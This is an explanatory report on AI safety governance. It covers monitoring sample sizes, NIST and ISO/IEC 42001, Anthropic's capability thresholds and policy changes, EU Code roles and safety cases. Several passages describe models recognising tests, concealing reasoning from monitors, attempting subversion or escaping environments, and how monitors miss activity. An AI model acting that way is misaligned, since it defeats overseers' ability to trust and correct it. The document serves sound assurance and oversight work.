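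The pass mark allows some blocked attempts because a block shows that the filter is working. If any attempt counted as a failure, staff would have a reason to approve more addresses. A large number of blocked attempts still needs investigating, since the agent may be looking for a way out. The assessor should also read the list of approved addresses, because a manager could meet the requirement by approving the whole internet, which would leave the agent unrestricted.

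Software can catch an agent using a forbidden address, but it may take a person to notice an agent misusing a permitted one. The chance of finding such misuse depends on how many runs staff review. If the company carries out 10,000 runs a month, staff read 500 of them, or 5%. If 10 runs contain misuse, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To raise the chance to 95%, staff would have to read about 26% of all runs. Even if they find nothing wrong in 500 runs, there could still be up to about 60 bad ones that month, at the usual 95% level of confidence. These figures assume that readers recognise every problem they see, so the real chance of detection is probably lower and the possible number of bad runs higher. A promise to "review a sample" therefore commits a company to very little unless it states the sample size.

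### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 contribute

Companies don't have to invent this procedure from nothing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and groups the work under four headings:

- Govern covers policies, roles and accountability.
- Map covers the system's purpose, its setting and what could go wrong.
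- Measure covers tests and other ways of tracking the risks.
- Manage covers deciding what to do about them, including how to switch off a system that is not behaving as intended.

The framework is most useful as a check for missing parts. For the agent rule, it would lead a company to ask who is responsible, how much risk it will accept and who can disconnect the agent. It leaves the answers to the company, including how much risk is tolerable. When a company says it "follows NIST", outsiders learn which questions it asked, but they still need to see the criteria it set for passing.

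Companies can also seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess its risks, choose controls, check whether they work and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must explain which it uses and why it left out any others.

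A certifier first reads the organisation's documents, then checks whether staff follow the system by interviewing them and sampling records. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check every year. For the invented company, a certifier would look for someone responsible for the agent rule, evidence that staff carried out the monthly reviews, and a record of how they dealt with any failure. A company without such routines probably couldn't keep a safety promise for long.

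But the certificate doesn't show that a given model is safe. The standard doesn't limit how many breaches a company can tolerate, so one that allowed 500 a month could still have a working management system. Buyers should check the scope written on the certificate, which may cover one department or product and leave out the model they intend to use.

Standards for general-purpose models are less developed. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the AI Act, but only for high-risk systems. The Act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised European standard, meaning one that the EU formally recognises. A provider that followed such a standard would be presumed to comply with the duties it covered. In late 2026 there was still no such standard, and the General-Purpose AI Code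 of Practice was used instead. The Code requires providers of the riskiest models to define measurable levels of risk and say which they would accept, but the providers choose the levels. International AI standards also concentrate on management and risk processes, and set no agreed score at which a general-purpose model becomes too dangerous to release.

### Capability thresholds

Developers have therefore written their own capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a company says it will need stronger safeguards. Thresholds let a company make rules about dangers that don't exist yet. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

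Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four:

- A model can significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- A model can take the place of one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
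- A company or government relies on an AI system so heavily, and gives it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely.
- AI can do the work of top research teams, or speed it up dramatically, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research itself.

Anthropic has defined the fourth threshold most precisely. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means achieving two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year made models nine times better by some measure, a doubled year would make them 81 times better (9 × 9). The comparison is with both the rate Anthropic would expect without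 significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

Even this definition left room for dispute. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, but that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

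A second METR study estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That range runs from well below the threshold to well above it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot narrow the range much. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

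On 10 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Acting on a forecast is sensible because by the time test scores prove that progress has doubled, the research that doubled it is already finished. But Anthropic didn't say in the filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so nobody outside the company can test the forecast.

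At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The policy also requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. In November the company treated the threshold as crossed because of its expected pace of progress, but it did not name a model, so it is unclear which reports this rule now covers.

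### When the author can change the rule

Anthropic used to promise more than plans and reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in its original commitment that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

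Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that general commitment. It separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and did not commit Anthropic to doing the latter alone. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment may apply if one serious competitor is careless.

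Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. Slower laboratory trials gave unclear results, and stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. The research organisation RAND had called the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement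 to Business Insider.

Critics objected mainly that people had relied on the promise. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and that some no longer trusted any laboratory's safety promises.

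Nathan Calvin, another critic, added that Anthropic had created a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei responds by listing costly decisions the company has made for safety, including strict biological filters and the delay of a model. Those decisions count in Anthropic's favour, but they don't address the criticism about binding rules. Anthropic uses the compliance framework to meet its legal transparency duties, so an Illinois auditor may check that document instead of the better-known policy.

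Anthropic's point about ambiguity is persuasive, and the November dispute supports it. The old policy was also seriously incomplete. Anthropic promised to pause but left the safeguards for the higher levels largely undefined, so nobody could have said whether the company had met them. It could have set easy requirements and kept the word "pause", but that would have been harder for outsiders to notice and arguably worse. The argument from competition is weaker. A promise to hold back is mostly needed when rivals are pressing ahead, so one that lapses under competition gives little protection. The new policy has a clearer threshold for automated research than the old one, but crossing it has fewer consequences.

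Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. Some changes strengthened it. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Other changes loosened the policy. In version 3.0 Anthropic promised feedback from separate internal reviewers, but in version 3.4 it promises only "comprehensive internal feedback". Ordinary staff were also given the unredacted risk reports under version 3.0, whereas version 3.4 guarantees them to at least 200 employees and the rest get a lightly redacted copy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but need not give advance notice.

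Assessors can still work with rules like these if they record which version applied on the day of each decision and compare it with the versions before and after. They can also look for promises with a date and a measure. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological filters. The goal was specific enough that the company could have missed it, though Anthropic judged the result itself and had set no penalty for missing it.

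On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This rule would be even easier to check, because an assessor with access to the company's records could compare two dates. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such measures as voluntary first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, the company can shorten the wait by its own decision.

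## Assigning responsibility inside a company

Developers write most of their own safety rules, so it matters a great deal who inside the company judges whether a model meets them. The engineers who built a safeguard understand it best, but they have spent months on it and their colleagues are waiting to launch, which can make it hard for them to judge it impartially. A developer therefore needs to divide the work so that nobody approves their own safety claims. Commitment 8 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to do this.

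### The four responsibilities

The commitment, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising the whole process of assessing and reducing risk. Ownership means managing the risks themselves and leading the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping and checking on the owners, partly by carrying out risk assessments. Assurance means telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether all of this is adequate.

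| Responsibility | Usual holder | What the holder needs | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body | Full findings, technical advice and time to read them before a launch | The full board |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them | Authority to change the model, its safeguards or the launch date | The chief executive |
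| Support and monitoring | An executive with no research or product duties, such as a chief risk officer | Testers, computing power and access to the model | The chief executive, with direct access to the board committee |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit, with help from outside assessors where appropriate | Access to records and staff at every level | The board committee |

Measure 8.1 of the Code names these holders and requires assurance to be given to the board or another independent body. Companies decide the other reporting lines, so the table shows the usual corporate arrangement. Smaller companies can simplify this by making a single director responsible for oversight.

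Under the full version, the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may create the risk. Otherwise, a head of research could declare their own model safe.

A company that follows the whole pattern can presume that it has met Measure 8.1. It may instead divide the work differently to suit its structure, but then it has to be ready to explain why that division is adequate. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) warns that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures may conflict with how companies already assign responsibility. That is a real drawback, but some conflict is inevitable if the existing arrangement lets product managers approve their own launches.

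The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how companies should interpret the commitment. It recommends priorities for dividing responsibilities, allocating resources and building a healthy risk culture. It focuses on the division of responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for that part. The study interprets the Code by its wording, context and purpose, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

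The study also applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality ties the effort a rule demands to its aim, and *effet utile* favours the reading that gives a rule practical effect. *Effet utile* could matter a great deal to a company that appoints a chief risk officer but provides no testers, because the appointment might match the wording of Measure 8.1 while leaving the officer unable to do the job.

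### The three lines model

According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), the four responsibilities closely match the Three Lines Model, a way of organising risk management that most listed companies use and that is particularly popular in finance. Large companies spread risk work across legal, compliance and security teams. Without coordination, these teams may duplicate some checks and miss others.

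In a bank, the first line includes the staff who make loans, who want the business and are responsible for the risk that borrowers will not repay. The second line is the risk department, which helps lending staff assess borrowers and challenges loans that look too risky. The third line is internal audit, which makes no loans and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs properly.

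At an AI developer, the research and product teams are the first of three lines and own the risks. The chief risk officer's team is the second line and monitors those risks. Internal audit is the third, and the board committee oversees all three. External assessors and regulators are outside the three lines and are more independent than any employee.

The model has critics, and Schuett's earlier paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), draws on banking literature that includes a version with four lines. The boundary between the first and second lines may also be hard to draw in an AI company. A safety researcher who designs a filter against weapons requests is doing first-line work, despite the job title. If the same researcher then writes the official assessment of how well the filter works, the company has no second line for that risk.

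### Following one release decision

Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing a model unless its safeguards block at least 99% of dangerous biology requests in a specified test. The company and figures are invented, but the roles are those in the Code.

The safeguards team, which is part of the research department, runs the test and writes the first report. It sends 2,000 dangerous requests to the version that customers will use, and the safeguards block all but 26. That is 98.7%, slightly below the required rate. The head of research, who is responsible for the risk, argues that ten of the 26 were harmless questions that had been mislabelled. Excluding those ten leaves 16 failures out of 1,990, which raises the score to 99.2%. The head of research signs the report and recommends a release the following Tuesday.

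The argument may be honest, since test sets do contain mistakes, but the team looked for them only among the requests that counted against it. The chief risk officer's staff therefore also check a sample of the blocked requests and find no errors. They then show the ten disputed requests to a biologist who did not work on the safeguards. The biologist agrees that three are harmless but considers the other seven dangerous. Removing those three leaves 23 failures in 1,997 requests, or 98.8% blocked, and the risk officer refuses to sign.

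Measure 8.1 does not specify who can refuse a release, so each company must set its own rule. In this company, the head of research and the risk officer must both sign off on a release. Only the board committee can overrule a refusal, and it must give its reasons in writing. The chief executive can give the teams more staff but cannot supply a missing signature.

The safeguards team improves the filter and reruns the test with 2,000 new requests, because a better score on the old ones might only show that the filter now recognises them. This time 14 get through, for a score of 99.3%, and both executives sign nine days after the planned launch date.

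The board committee receives the failed result and the risk officer's written objection. It questions the risk officer without the head of research in the room, then allows the release. Some months later, internal audit checks that customers received the version the team had tested and that nobody had removed other results. It sends its findings directly to the committee.

Companies that sign the Code must keep records of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the Commission's AI Office on request. They don't have to keep these records in one place. For this release, a useful record would include both test results, the ten disputed requests, the name of the person who proposed leaving those requests out, the refusal and the final signatures.

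Developers make many choices of this kind. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that deciding what counts as a conclusive test, or when to stop testing, affects how safe a model is, but that nobody requires developers to disclose these choices as decisions. It proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating how companies make them. The duty to record key decisions partly answers this criticism, at least for companies that have signed the Code, but the Code does not define a key decision. A company could record the approval of a release and leave out the decision to drop ten requests, even though the result depended on dropping them.

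### What is known about real developers

Most of what outsiders know about how the largest developers assign responsibility comes from the companies' own statements. These describe a procedure but cannot prove that staff follow it when doing so could delay or stop a launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers have internal panels that discuss how to design, develop and review new systems safely, and that committees, trusts and ethics boards can also provide oversight.

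OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a campaigning nonprofit's assessment of the main developers, calls on OpenAI to remove that power. OpenAI could reasonably reply that its executives, unlike the advisory group, answer for the whole company. But those executives also answer for revenue and launch dates, so if they keep the power to override the group, the board should at least see every override, along with the group's objection. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has also described how its safety work matches the EU Code.

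Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to cover models it uses internally, but the index still recommends that the company establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit. Outsiders who don't know who approves a release can't check whether that person also ran the project.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but these do not make clear whether the officer belongs to the first line or the second. By the paper's criteria, an executive risk officer should make sure the risk process runs properly but should not own the risks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of a risk report, is closer to the independent oversight body that the Code describes.

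### Internal audit

In corporate governance, internal audit is a permanent team that examines whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of to senior managers. People often use the term more loosely for any check by a company's own employees. A team of employees that attacks a model to find its weaknesses is testing the model, and internal audit in the strict sense would check whether that team had enough time and whether its findings reached the people who decided on the release.

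Schuett argues that an internal audit team could find risk practices that don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the danger. Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

The main arguments for internal audit at AI developers are its breadth and permanence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), written partly to help companies carry out Commitment 8, points out that internal auditors can examine a model, the system around it and the company's decision-making. They can also keep monitoring all three as they change, whereas an outside assessor may see only one release. The White House Accord pairs an outside auditor or evaluator with an internal team that checks controls.

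Schuett also notes that internal audit slows work down and that senior managers can capture it, for example by influencing what the auditors examine. It also depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. This may be the hardest problem for an AI developer, because someone trained to audit accounts may not notice that a test failed to bring out a model's full abilities. The company can lend the auditors some of its own researchers, but those researchers should not audit their own work or work that their usual manager is responsible for.

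### Resources, pay and launch pressure

Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must oversee the resources that go to everyone with one of the four responsibilities. These resources include staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to forget, but a risk team that has to borrow computers from the research department can run its tests only when the researchers don't need them all, and they may need them all in the week before a launch.

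Pay can undermine a chief risk officer's independence, even if the company's structure looks independent. If the officer's bonus depends on how many models the company releases, the officer loses money by refusing to approve one. The Code treats incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but sets no rules on bonuses. A company could base the officer's bonus on whether internal audit found the risk assessments accurate and complete, and let the board committee decide the amount. The committee should also have to approve the officer's dismissal, since the threat of being fired can influence the officer as much as a bonus.

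Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams under pressure to sign off early, which suggests that companies also need rules about launch dates. A company can promise its risk team a minimum number of days with the finished model, so that if training ends a week late, the launch moves back a week too. Without such a rule, the company will probably make up the lost time by cutting testing, which is usually one of the last steps.

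### Raising concerns and protecting those who do

An engineer who sees a manager remove unfavorable test results needs a way to report it that does not go through that manager. Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact point, because it is independent of senior management and can take the matter to the board. Some employees may still distrust anyone on the company's payroll, so they also need a way to report to the authorities.

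Measure 8.3 of the Code gives examples of a healthy risk culture but does not make each one compulsory. In such a company, staff know about the reporting channels and use them, and the company acts on the reports. Managers communicate the safety framework clearly and allow people to challenge decisions. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year, and does not dismiss, demote, sue or otherwise punish people for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. EU whistleblower law applies separately, and the California and Illinois laws contain their own protections for staff.

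The experts who led the drafting of the chapter thought that the legal protection available to whistleblowers in July 2025 was too limited. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office that would allow anonymous messages, set deadlines for replies and explain how to handle trade secrets. Guidance on trade secrets matters because nearly everything a whistleblower at an AI developer could reveal is confidential, and employees may not know what they can lawfully pass on.

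Anonymity is also hard to provide in a small team. If only four people saw the original results of a biology test, even an unsigned complaint about missing results points to one of them. Whoever receives the complaint can protect the person who made it by asking for the records of several tests at once, as if for a routine check.

If a reporting channel receives no reports, staff may have nothing to complain about, or they may be afraid to speak up. The Code suggests anonymous surveys that ask whether people feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them, which can help show which explanation is right.

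### Signs that the structure exists only on paper

A company can fill all four roles and still let the product team decide everything. An assessor can often detect this by reading a year's records.

A risk officer who has approved 30 releases and never refused one may still be reviewing them properly, because teams that expect a refusal often fix the problem before they ask for a signature. In that case the drafts should show failed tests, rewritten assessments and postponed dates. If the drafts show no disagreements either, the officer is probably signing whatever arrives. The assessor should also compare the dates of the risk assessment and the launch, because an assessment finished after the launch cannot have influenced it.

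Reporting lines are easier to check. If the assurance team reports to the head of product, the person whose work it judges controls its budget and promotions. This departs from the Code's pattern, in which assurance goes to the board or another independent body. Some companies may add a second reporting line from the auditors to the board committee. An assessor can test whether that line works by asking when the auditors last met the committee without managers present, and what changed afterwards.

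A committee that sees only summaries depends on whoever writes them. In the invented release, the head of research could have told the directors that the safeguards beat the 99% target after the team corrected some labelling errors. The head of research might have believed this, and the directors would have had no reason to ask about the ten requests. Directors cannot read every test result, and most would not understand them all, but they can insist on receiving the risk officer's own assessment and any written objections. They can also ask to see the records behind a few results they choose from each release.

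## Assembling evidence that the safeguards work

A director who asks for the records behind a result may receive test scores, a log of alerts or a memo from the engineer who built the filter. All of these can be accurate but irrelevant to the claim being assessed. A high refusal rate, for instance, does not show whether a thief could copy the model. An assessor therefore needs to identify which claim the evidence is meant to support before judging how strong it is.

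### Eight kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can support | What it cannot show | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model can do a certain task, or failed at it with the methods tried | That nobody could get more out of it | Models reach the top score; better tools make old models more able |
| Tests of behaviour | How often the model lies, cheats or exceeds its instructions in the situations tested | That it acts the same way elsewhere | Further training changes its behaviour |
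| Attempts to break safeguards | How much effort particular attackers needed | That no other attack works | Attackers share new methods; engineers change the filter |
| Monitoring records | What agents did where a monitor was running | What happened elsewhere, or what the monitor failed to recognise | New products create activity that nobody monitors |
| Security tests | Whether testers could get into or out of particular systems | That a stronger attacker or model would fail | Software changes; new models are better at hacking |
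| Training records | What the company rewarded the model for, and what data it used | What the model learned as a result | The company trains the model again |
| Staff interviews and surveys | How people actually work, and what worries them | Technical facts that the staff have not measured | People leave, forget or move on to newer models |
| Incident logs | That certain failures happened, and how staff responded | That there were no others | The company changes its systems, and old failures become a poor guide |

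Capability tests are more convincing when the model succeeds, because a model that fails may only have needed better tools or more attempts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised this point about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had found unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR thought that an expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might let the model do hour-long software tasks reliably. METR did not think this would make the model dangerous.

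Attempts to break safeguards, often called red-teaming, produce figures that are easy to misread. If testers try 3,000 dangerous requests chosen at random and none gets through, the true success rate for such requests is probably below one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose requests at random, and one who finds a wording that works will keep using it, so their success rate could be higher.

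Monitoring records are valuable because they come from real work, but they cover only the work that is monitored. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI expanded in August. Automatic classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns an apparent breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to monitor less.

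Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a monitor can miss. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), several hacking incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions). All of them happened in a part of its operations where it checked only 0.2% of activity. Another incident involved an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored automatically. Finding no incidents in either place would have been very weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

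Training records can have similar gaps. Anthropic scanned the tasks it had used to train Claude Opus 4.6 for rewards that might encourage the model to seek power. The scan failed on 4% of the tasks, and Anthropic's staff then did a basic check of those by hand. METR learned both facts only because it asked, and it disclosed them in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*.

Interviews can reveal problems that no technical test would find. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face break-in because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed.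 An assessor who had interviewed them in the spring could have learned of the weakness before any agent exploited it. Staff can also be mistaken or hold grudges, so an assessor should look for records that confirm what they say, such as the messages the reporters had seen in this case.

### Why a good result may not carry over

Testers build a simplified version of the world, with a limited set of tasks and a known end. Customers then use the model for months, often alongside other agents, on tasks the testers didn't anticipate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test settings.

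A model may also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. For example, testers might leave a password where an agent can find it and watch whether the agent uses it. An agent that notices the trap may leave the password alone, and the testers will record good behaviour that might not occur in ordinary work. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models were becoming so aware of their situation that researchers were losing the ability to evaluate how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

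Transluce's experiment suggested that models' written reasoning no longer reliably shows whether they have noticed. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or writing misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. METR warned in 2025 that a model might be able to act on a misaligned goal without writing it down.

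Testers can reduce the problem by making scenarios more realistic, measuring how often models notice the test, and comparing the results with records of real use. These steps don't prove that a model behaves well when it thinks nobody is checking. But Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that tests are among the best evidence the industry has, and Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models that cheat on a task are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal.

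Evaluation awareness weakens evidence of good behaviour much more than evidence of bad behaviour. A model that breaks out of a test environment has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being tested. If it stays inside, the reason may be that it was unable to escape, was unwilling to, or recognised the test. A developer that wants to rely on good behaviour therefore needs several kinds of evidence that would not all fail for the same reason.

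### Joining claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is one way to combine this evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

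The claim is the statement that the developer wants others to accept. The argument explains why the claim would be true if certain conditions held, and the evidence shows whether they do hold. Here is a small safety case for the invented developer that tested its biology safeguards before a release. Its claim is that releasing the model will not give people without specialist training significant help in making a biological weapon. Capability tests showed that the model knows enough to help, so the argument depends on the safeguards. The release is acceptable if four conditions hold:

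1. The filter blocks dangerous requests. In the final test it blocked 1,986 of 2,000.
2. Skilled attackers cannot easily get past it. Outside specialists attacked it for two weeks and obtained only fragments of useful answers.
3. Every request to the model passes through the filter. An engineer has confirmed this in writing. (Weakest assumption.)
4. Staff find and close new gaps before anyone can use them to make a weapon. In the past year they closed every known gap within two days.

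The third condition is the weakest because the developer has tested the filter thoroughly but has only one person's word that it is always on, and a better test score would not fix that. Something like this happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A test of the filter during those eleven months could have given an excellent result without revealing the gap.

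The hypothetical developer could strengthen its evidence for the third condition by listing every route to the model, sending a harmless marked request through each one, and checking that the filter records every request. It would have to repeat this whenever it added a route.

Writing the case out this way also shows how doubts add up, which a reader of four reassuring paragraphs may not notice. If the four conditions are independent and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold is only about 81% (0.95⁴).

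Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, which began with the agreements of November 2026, offers a real example of claims matched to evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer:

- Training did not reward subversion, which Apollo can check against training data and records of changes made during training.
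- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, which depends on monitoring records.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about detection matters most because the claim about internal use depends on it. If models can subvert their developer without leaving visible reasoning, the lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence that none occurred.

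### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

The July break-in showed that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. Ideally, OpenAI wrote, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but it called this an "aspirational north star" because each level of capability brings new kinds of complexity that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

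OpenAI wants the case to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains the model, and monitors the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures: staff and agents review the training data, the company stores agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and an urgent alert can pause a run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model by employees and customers.

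OpenAI's internal review has some strong features. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissent that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

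According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

Critics object to both the contents of the guidelines and the thinking behind them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Mowshowitz welcomes the list but argues that following all of it would not give a company a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of listing known risks because such a list may be incomplete. He would also count an attempt to cause harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, and would give the board and technical staff a veto.

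Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. Heelan thinks a company should train a model in this way only if it can guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that any difficulty in doing so is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic.

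Heelan's standard would be hard to meet in full, because no engineer can guarantee that nothing will go wrong. But he is right that the risk falls on people who have no say in it. Under the guidelines, OpenAI's own leaders decide how much danger to other people's computers is acceptable. OpenAI has since moved part of the way towards his position. In November it wrote that the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, to test whether the barriers work.

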